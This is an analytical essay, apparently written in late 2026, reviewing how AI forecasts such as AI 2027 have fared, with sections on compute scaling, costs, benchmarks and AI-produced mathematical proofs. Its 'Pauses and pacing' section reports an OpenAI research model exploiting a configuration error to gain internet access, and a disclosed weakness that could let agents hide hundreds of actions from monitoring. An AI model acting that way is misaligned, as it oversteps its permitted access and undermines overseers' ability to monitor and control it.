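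The descriptive predictions did better. The authors count their predictions of stumbling agents and the rise of coding agents as correct. They admit that the race was closer than they had expected, with the top American companies zero to two months apart. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had already found that the mid-2025 predictions came true only about a month late, though it noted that these were the easiest to verify.

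By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of actual progress to 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The political prediction in "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, looked like a miss, because the group had seen no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects. China was about seven months behind the American frontier, close to the six months in the scenario.

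### Revenue ahead of the story

The leading AI company's revenue has exceeded the forecasts in *AI 2027* from the start. *AI 2027* predicted that this company would have revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Todd reports that the scenario forecast $38 billion for September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion, about 70% more.

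These figures are annualised, meaning they project recent revenue over a full year. The scenario puts OpenBrain's annualised revenue at $55 billion at the end of 2026, a level Anthropic had passed by September. The scenario also gives $35 billion as OpenBrain's total revenue for 2026, which is lower because a fast-growing company earns much less over the whole year than its December rate implies.

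Revenue is hard evidence that businesses want the product, because it comes from customers rather than forecasters, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up AI research. A company could earn $65 billion from coding tools without getting any closer to Agent-4.

In November the research speed-up moved from the worst category to the best. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and one near the low end would probably put Anthropic behind the scenario again.

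The estimate also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress that much by November. Either research sped up suddenly in the autumn or one of the estimates is badly wrong. The "five months ahead" result is therefore much less reliable than the revenue comparison, although it concerns something more important.

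### Anthropic's deadline

In March 2025, Anthropic advised the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would have the Nobel-level ability in most disciplines that Amodei describes, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work on a task alone for days or weeks.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction and tried to state it precisely enough to test. Redwood, an AI safety group, thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. It would also have liked intermediate predictions, so that outsiders could tell early whether things were on course.

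As of early December 2026, the prediction has not been met, and a few months remain. Mathematics comes closest. OpenAI claimed in September to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, which would be Nobel-level work if the solution holds up, though Todd points out that formal validation could take years. Other parts of the prediction look much further off. Agents still lack the continual learning that Hassabis listed as unsolved in April, and "most disciplines" covers far more than mathematics and code. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and a company that already had a tireless Nobel-level researcher in most fields would presumably have passed that milestone.

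A miss would not necessarily be large. Todd finds that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which is very uncertain, Anthropic's forecast of about 20 months would become 20 to 60, and powerful AI would arrive between now and early 2030.

Individual claims have done worse than that rule suggests. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's forecast as mostly false and McLau's as false. If the September proof is right, McLau was wrong about the model and early by about nine months. It is hard to say how far off Musk's claim was because it was so vague.

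### The curve under the story

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, wrote the most detailed criticism of *AI 2027*, examining the model behind its forecast dates. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

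If the first doubling on such a curve takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. The doubling times add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Ten doublings take about 26 months and 20 take about 35, so an AI that starts with a horizon about a thousand times shorter, and needs 20 doublings instead of ten, reaches the same horizon only nine months later. titotal objected that this makes today's AI almost irrelevant to the forecast, and that neither the past data nor the authors' arguments justified the curve.

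The authors defended the trend's general shape. They argued that an AI able to do tasks of any length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend has to bend upwards somewhere. But they corrected the model, and changes they made in July 2025 moved its median date back by a year and a half. They also admitted that one published curve had not been generated properly from the model. This error affects the grading as well, because progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the real model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve.

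titotal's main point has lasted. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including strong disagreement about how sharply the curve bends. It now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland had never fully trusted the original model either. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes that he hadn't found.

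### Five steps at 80%

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects that *AI 2027* depends on a long series of uncertain events. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps, and 80% would be too high for some of them.

Lifland concedes most of this. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue about, even if each one is unlikely. The scenario illustrates one path among many.

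Multiplying the steps' probabilities counts more against the exact story than against its outcome, which other routes could also reach. In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, but AI could automate research without that theft. Suppose the exact five-step path has a 33% chance, and half of the other possibilities lead to the same outcome. The outcome's chance is then 33% plus half of 67%, or about 66%. The objection is much stronger when it concerns steps that every fast route needs. Any version of automated research in 2027 needs AI with good judgement about experiments, enough computing power to run them, and no deliberate halt.

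The same multiplication can support the slow view. If rapid change throughout the economy requires getting past five barriers, with an 80% chance of getting past each, there is a 67% chance that at least one will delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore argue for slow change without predicting which barrier will cause the delay.

The year in the title also causes confusion. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the year in which the total passes 50%, is 2029. This forecaster could write a story set in 2027 and still think AGI would probably come later.

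Writing a scenario one likely step at a time also tends to make it too fast, because a step planned for a few months can take years longer but can save at most those few months. If each of five steps most often takes four months but takes six on average, a scenario built from the most likely durations will last 20 months, while the average total is 30. A pace of 65 to 90% is about what one would expect from a decent forecast with this bias.

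Some sceptics have published dated predictions too. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks, which include following the plot of a new film and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, came from his bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about AI at the end of 2027. His view of progress in mathematics has fared worse. In 2025 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast of rapid progress there by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

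The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". If METR's estimate is right, the second prediction already looks doubtful, unless "meaningfully" requires more than AI being mainly responsible for doubling a company's rate of progress.

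## Arguments from the inputs and limits of AI training

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* assume that AI will keep improving quickly. The main theoretical reason to expect this is that companies keep increasing the inputs to training, and past increases have produced better models.

In March 2025 Todd published a clear version of the argument. He named four drivers of progress (larger pretraining, reinforcement learning, more inference compute and better agent scaffolding) and argued that all four would continue through 2028. He thought that by then AI might know every field as well as an expert and complete projects lasting several weeks on its own. He gave AI with transformative effects by around 2030 roughly even odds, though he admitted his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

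The argument holds only if money, chips and data remain available and continue to produce better models, and if the improvements include the abilities that expert work needs. Critics dispute each of these premises.

### The four drivers

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. More computation allows for more training text and more parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. In the past, each tenfold increase in computation brought a fairly steady gain on many benchmarks, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. But this means the computation required grows exponentially with the score. If each tenfold increase adds five points, a 15-point gain takes a thousand times as much computation.

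Reinforcement learning (RL) was still cheap in early 2025. Todd estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on computation for the RL stage of training its R1 model, so a large company could spend a thousand times more. He also expected each model's correct solutions to help train the next model, which could then solve harder problems.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that extra RL improves models much. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces his essays on the subject, he finds that RL scales much worse than pretraining or inference compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, a gain roughly half as large. Matching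 the inference gain would therefore take two such steps, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much RL.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, accepts the observation but is less confident in the number, because OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the computation axis. Better RL methods can also make the curve steeper. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in computation as an older one.

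More inference compute lets a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and choose the most common answer. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could think usefully for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour, and he expected the limit to reach a month. But users pay for the extra thinking on every task, whereas a company pays for training once.

Todd was less sure of agent scaffolding than of the other drivers. His case for it rested on reliability. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A small improvement in the model can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one. The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task and that mistakes are independent, and neither assumption is quite true. An agent that runs tests can fix its own errors, and one that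 misunderstands the task will get many steps wrong for the same reason.

Looking back in October 2026, Todd found that all four drivers had kept working. Of the benchmark levels he had projected for the end of 2026, he judged about three to be on track and three or four too low. He had also thought it possible that the faster progress since 2024 would slow to its earlier rate, but it didn't. This is good evidence for the drivers as a group but weaker evidence for any one of them, because a new model usually combines all four, and they run into different limits.

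### Effective compute

Researchers often combine the main inputs into one number, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute is the number of calculations that training uses. Algorithmic efficiency measures how few calculations a method needs to reach a given performance, compared with older methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculations, efficiency has tripled.

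If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold over two years. If physical compute only doubles each year while efficiency still triples, effective compute grows 36-fold over two years.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after two years | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
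|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 225x | 2.6 years |
| 4x | 3x | 144x | 2.8 years |
| 2x | 3x | 36x | 3.9 years |
| 2x | 1.5x | 9x | 6.3 years |

Todd used the rate in the second row. Five years at that rate give an increase of about 250,000-fold, close to the jump he estimated between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He therefore expected that a model of around 2028 could be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

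Estimates of efficiency gains vary widely, partly because people measure different things. For training, Todd and Aschenbrenner both used a gain of about threefold a year. For running models, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. It also found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Only the training figure belongs in the table, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and sellers cut their margins, neither of which lets the same amount of training computation achieve more.

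The two factors also depend on each other, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. At three companies that Epoch AI examined, including OpenAI, final training runs took only a small share of the computing budget for research and development. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too, and the last row of the table would be a better guide than the third.

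### Money, chips and power

The leading companies have been expanding faster than the chip industry, which they can do only by taking a growing share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a combined share of 20% would grow to about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five.

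Once they can no longer gain share, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Doubling it annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

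Growth could slow without stopping suddenly. A company that bought the same number of chips every year would double its stock in the second year, add 50% in the third and add 33% in the fourth.

Funding for AI has continued so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, to more than $40 billion. In 2025, Todd listed weak revenue as one way that progress could stall, but this now looks much less likely in the next year or two. Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September was well above its computing bill, though it has other costs.

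Power is a slower-moving problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record electrical capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Record computing capacity has doubled every seven months over the same period, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The gap between these rates roughly matches the 40% annual improvement in chips' energy efficiency. Todd calculated in 2025 that steady chip sales would bring AI to at least 4% of US electricity use by 2028. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 40% and require many new power stations.

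Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI found that a cluster of about 100,000 chips typically takes one to two years, while Meta's Hyperion site will need four or five. Companies therefore have to commit money to the next generation before they know whether the current one pays off.

Epoch AI describes another possible limit, which it calls the latency wall. Training consists of a long series of updates, and each update takes a minimum time because data has to travel between and within chips. Adding chips makes each update bigger but can't shorten that minimum, so at some size a run would take too long.

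Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in compute, investment, data and energy will probably continue to 2030, but the essay on frontier companies' share of compute calls their growth unsustainable without a fundamental change in the world. Both can be right if AI revenue is enough to pay for further expansion. The case for growth beyond about 2028 is then partly circular, because the money depends on the progress it is supposed to produce.

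### Running out of text

Efficient pretraining increases model size and the amount of training text together, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires roughly ten times as much text. The internet isn't growing that fast. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, suggests that text is plausibly already scarce for models trained with 2026 compute and likely to be very scarce by 2028 to 2030.

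Todd thought in 2025 that there would be enough data to train the 2028 models, and that a shortage would matter less than it once had because models can generate their own training data. For example, a company can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, then train it on only the correct solutions. A checker removes most of the bad examples, which avoids the usual worry about models learning from their own mistakes. This method works best for mathematics and code. Companies have no comparable way to generate reliable records of good management decisions, so a shortage of text could make AI's abilities more uneven without slowing its progress in mathematics.

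### The price of a completed task

Even if companies can train an expert-level system, it may cost too much to use. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate an "hourly" cost for agents, dividing the price of a task by the hours a skilled person would need for it. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour on this chart. xAI's Grok 4 cost as little as $0.40 an hour at its most economical task length but $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones.

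OpenAI's o3 was the most expensive model, at $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, which it completed half the time. Each attempt cost about $525, so each completed task cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for a person. Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which might be several times too high. He considered the chart moderate evidence that costs rise faster than task length, which would make the newest abilities increasingly uneconomical.

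Epoch AI objects that Ord compared only models that were the best available at their release, and that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly after that. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in real use.

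Ord and Epoch can both be right, because Ord describes the price of a new ability and Epoch describes how that price changes later. Suppose an agent that can newly do a task costs ten times as much as a human. If its cost falls fivefold a year, it matches the human price after about 17 months, and if tenfold, after a year. A hundredfold gap would take two to three years to close at those rates. High running costs would delay the economic effects of expert-level AI but not prevent them, unless the initial gap keeps widening.

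The Bun port suggests that the gap doesn't always exist. Its computation cost about $55,000 per engineer-year, or about $28 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year, which is less than a quarter of Ord's human rate. However, Bun had unusually good tests, and few jobs make failure so easy to detect. Scarcity may also keep prices up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year. It also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

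### Pauses and pacing

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted less than a month, so on its own it would delay a development forecast for 2028 by a few weeks at most.

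Companies may have to pause more often to repair weaknesses in their internal systems as models get better at finding them, and calculations of effective compute do not account for these pauses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

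Amodei went further in September and called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. An industry agreement could have a much larger effect than one company's pause. If it cut yearly growth in physical compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold, and efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow 56-fold in two years instead of 225-fold. But a company that slows down alone mostly just loses ground to rivals. Amodei's call is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown until several companies, probably including Chinese ones, train less than they could.

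### A model of the world

Some critics think that more compute won't be enough, because language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that language models lack a model of the world. His example was that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, GPT-4 answered correctly when asked what happens to the object.

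That refuted the example, but a model can describe familiar physics and still fail to predict the effects of its own actions in a new environment, which unfamiliar video games test. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* attributes language models' poor play to training on text instead of sequences of game states and actions. It proposes that a general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours. If language models did this across many new games without special software, LeCun's objection would be much weaker.

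They have moved some way towards it. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that leading models won more than 90% of games of the card-based video game Slay the Spire and its sequel at the easiest setting, and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier they could barely win at all. GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence, because players have written extensively about Slay the Spire online. Neither test provides much evidence about handling real objects, where LeCun's objection may still hold. The objection looks considerably weaker for expert work done on a computer than it did in 2022.

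### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel objects that language models don't learn on the job. New employees may be of little use in their first week, but they learn from corrections, pick up preferences and small tricks, and are much better after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can rely only on its context window and its notes, and it may not use the notes well.

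Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a direct test of Patel's objection, in which models repeatedly play a complex, fairly obscure board game and take notes between attempts. Epoch chose a game that models were unlikely to have memorised and that needs little spatial reasoning, so a low score should not just reflect poor vision. A steady rise in scores from the first playthrough to the last would be strong evidence against the objection. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign of such a rise.

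In October Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. A high score doesn't by itself show that a model learned from its attempts, because it could have spotted the trick on its first reading of the rules. Evidence of learning would be better results in later attempts than in earlier ones.

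The objection that models don't learn on the job has held up best of the objections to the approach itself, but it may matter less than it seems. Developers can train a new model on records of past work every few months, and every copy then benefits, whereas a human employee's experience stays with one person. This helps with skills that many customers need, but it does little for a firm whose agent must remember why a particular client dislikes phone calls, unless keeping notes turns out to be enough.

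### Generalisation

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, and Gary Marcus argue that language models generalise poorly, doing well on problems that resemble their training examples but becoming unreliable on problems that differ from them. Chollet adds that companies pay large numbers of people to write examples that fill gaps in the training data. A model might then seem to be getting more intelligent when its training has merely covered more cases.

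Unsolved problems are a good test of whether models can go beyond their training data, because the solutions can't be in it. AI solved open problems in 2026, so the critics' claim that models only repeat or slightly rearrange what they have seen is implausible. Todd himself had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

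Chollet and Marcus could still be right that models need far more practice than people to become good at something new. That wouldn't keep AI from reaching expert level in fields where companies can supply the practice, such as mathematics, but it would be a serious obstacle in fields with few examples and slow feedback. A model that became competent at an unfamiliar profession after seeing about as many cases as a trainee does would be evidence against this narrower claim.

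### Work that can't be checked automatically

Todd thought the best case against his own argument was that RL needs quick, reliable checks, which much professional work doesn't offer. AI might therefore become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay mediocre at vague ones that depend on a lot of context. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's 100 hours of work and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work then takes 55 hours, so the engineer is only about 1.8 times as productive. Deciding which research to pursue is one of these vague tasks, so the same limit could keep AI from taking over AI research.

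Todd replied that AI was already handling longer tasks, which usually need more context, and that an agent can break a long job into short ones. He also noted that o1 had improved at legal reasoning, although its training focused on problems with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to fields beyond mathematics and coding. If that succeeds, fewer kinds of work will be uncheckable, even if skills transfer poorly between fields.

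In 2025 and 2026, AI progressed fastest in mathematics and programming, as we would expect if this objection were right, but nobody has shown that progress has stopped in work that is harder to check. The objection would fail if agents improved at jobs such as product planning about as fast as they have at coding, without special training for each job.

Slow feedback will be hard to avoid where skills do not carry over from other tasks. A test of a program can finish in a minute, but a company may need a year to learn whether its product plan was good. The wait for one piece of training signal is then about 500,000 times as long, and more chips would not shorten it.

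## Tests of expert knowledge, reasoning and computer use

Critics and defenders of language models disagree about what training can achieve. The most direct way to find out is to give models difficult tasks and count how many they complete. The count also depends on how researchers choose the tasks, mark the answers and run the model, so one model can get very different scores on the same test.

### How researchers build and score a test

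To test expert knowledge, researchers typically ask specialists to write difficult questions and other specialists to check them. They often drop any question that current models answer correctly. New tests are hard for AI partly because of how the questions were chosen, so a low first score doesn't mean that models fail at most of what experts do.

Numbers and multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark. Code is nearly as easy, because automated tests can check it. For a legal memo, someone has to write a rubric listing the points a good memo must contain, and then a person or another model checks the memo against it.

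Scores on tasks with several steps depend heavily on whether partly finished tasks earn credit. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of five steps each, finishing four tasks and completing three steps in each of the other six. It scores 40% if only finished tasks count, but 76% if each completed step counts (38 steps out of 50). Both kinds of score exist for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate a computer, so one company's full-completion score cannot be compared with another's partial-credit score.

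Chance also affects scores. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so another model that passes 63 may be no better.

Human baselines differ between tests even more than marking rules do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with members of the public who tried the same puzzles. FrontierMath's problems take experts hours or days, so the relevant comparison is with a research mathematician who has that much time. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 fields, and nobody is an expert in all of them, so a model might outscore any one person and still do worse than the right specialist on every question.

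### Scores on the hardest tests

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) puts the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 5% at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year. By November 2026 it was 74.2%, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took the figure from Anthropic's own table. The model in that test could use tools, so part of the rise may come from looking things up. Artificial Analysis now lists the exam as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of how it tests models.

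FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became saturated in little more than a year, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the top systems. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports 98% on a corrected version of the test.

The ARC-AGI tests try to measure how well a system handles something new. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as passive intelligence and contrasts it with ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in a turn-based game without instructions. The agent has to find out by experimenting what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of these games, but every leading model scored below 1% when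 the test came out in March 2026.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%.

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in over 100 fields | About 5% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
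| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming by agents | 56.3% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

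On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol more in speed than in score. OpenAI estimates that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2, but on OSWorld 2.1, so that score isn't directly comparable. Apart from the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize measured, the latest figures come from the companies that sell the models.

### One model, several scores

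ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of scaffolding. The Standard version lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
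|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The model cost less to run at higher reasoning effort because it won in fewer moves. Effort changed the score by 24 points with the Standard scaffolding but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter.

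OpenAI had noticed this sensitivity before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffolding, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the features on.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics object to the higher score because rival developers can't use OpenAI's scaffolding. That is a good reason to use 62.7% when ranking companies, but a weaker one when judging what AI can do, since a person playing the game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, and a customer would buy the model with its memory features on. It is fair to say that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, has mastered this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize denies that this proves AGI, because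 the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

Comparisons between companies' models can mislead when the scores cover different tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, using the partial-credit score. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable scored 60% on the 113 tasks, counting the other nine could have put its score anywhere from 55.6% to 63%, a range of 7.4 points, which is wider than the reported gap.

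### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved problems avoid the risk of memorised answers, but they come with no answer key, so checking a solution is harder.

Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write a proof so that a computer can verify every step. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and that the proof doesn't depend on hidden assumptions. Writing a proof in Lean has been very slow, but it may be getting faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours.

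In May 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, without step-by-step human guidance (BeInCrypto, *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*). The larger claims began in September with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers Millennium Prizes of $1 million each.

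Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that the work cost millions of dollars. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, they took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost $5.2 million. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

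The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, the versions in which an outside force may act on the fluid. This result is narrower than "AI solved Navier–Stokes" might suggest. Proving either statement would resolve the problem under its official wording, but OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

Scientific American traces the approach to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took it up about a year ago with help from Anthropic's models, and in August they proved the same kind of breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster and Alpöge say that OpenAI's proof drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, according to The Week's *Proof*. If they are right, the model had more of the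 answer available than a test on an open problem should allow, though it would still have had to complete the step from Euler to Navier–Stokes.

Outside checking has gone reasonably well so far. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution that differs from the one in the paper.

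| Result | Announced | State of outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof public and probably valid, but it differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts on many problems (OpenAI) | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
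| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof on 10 November; the written proof is unreleased |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Two Lean organisations certified it on 21 November |

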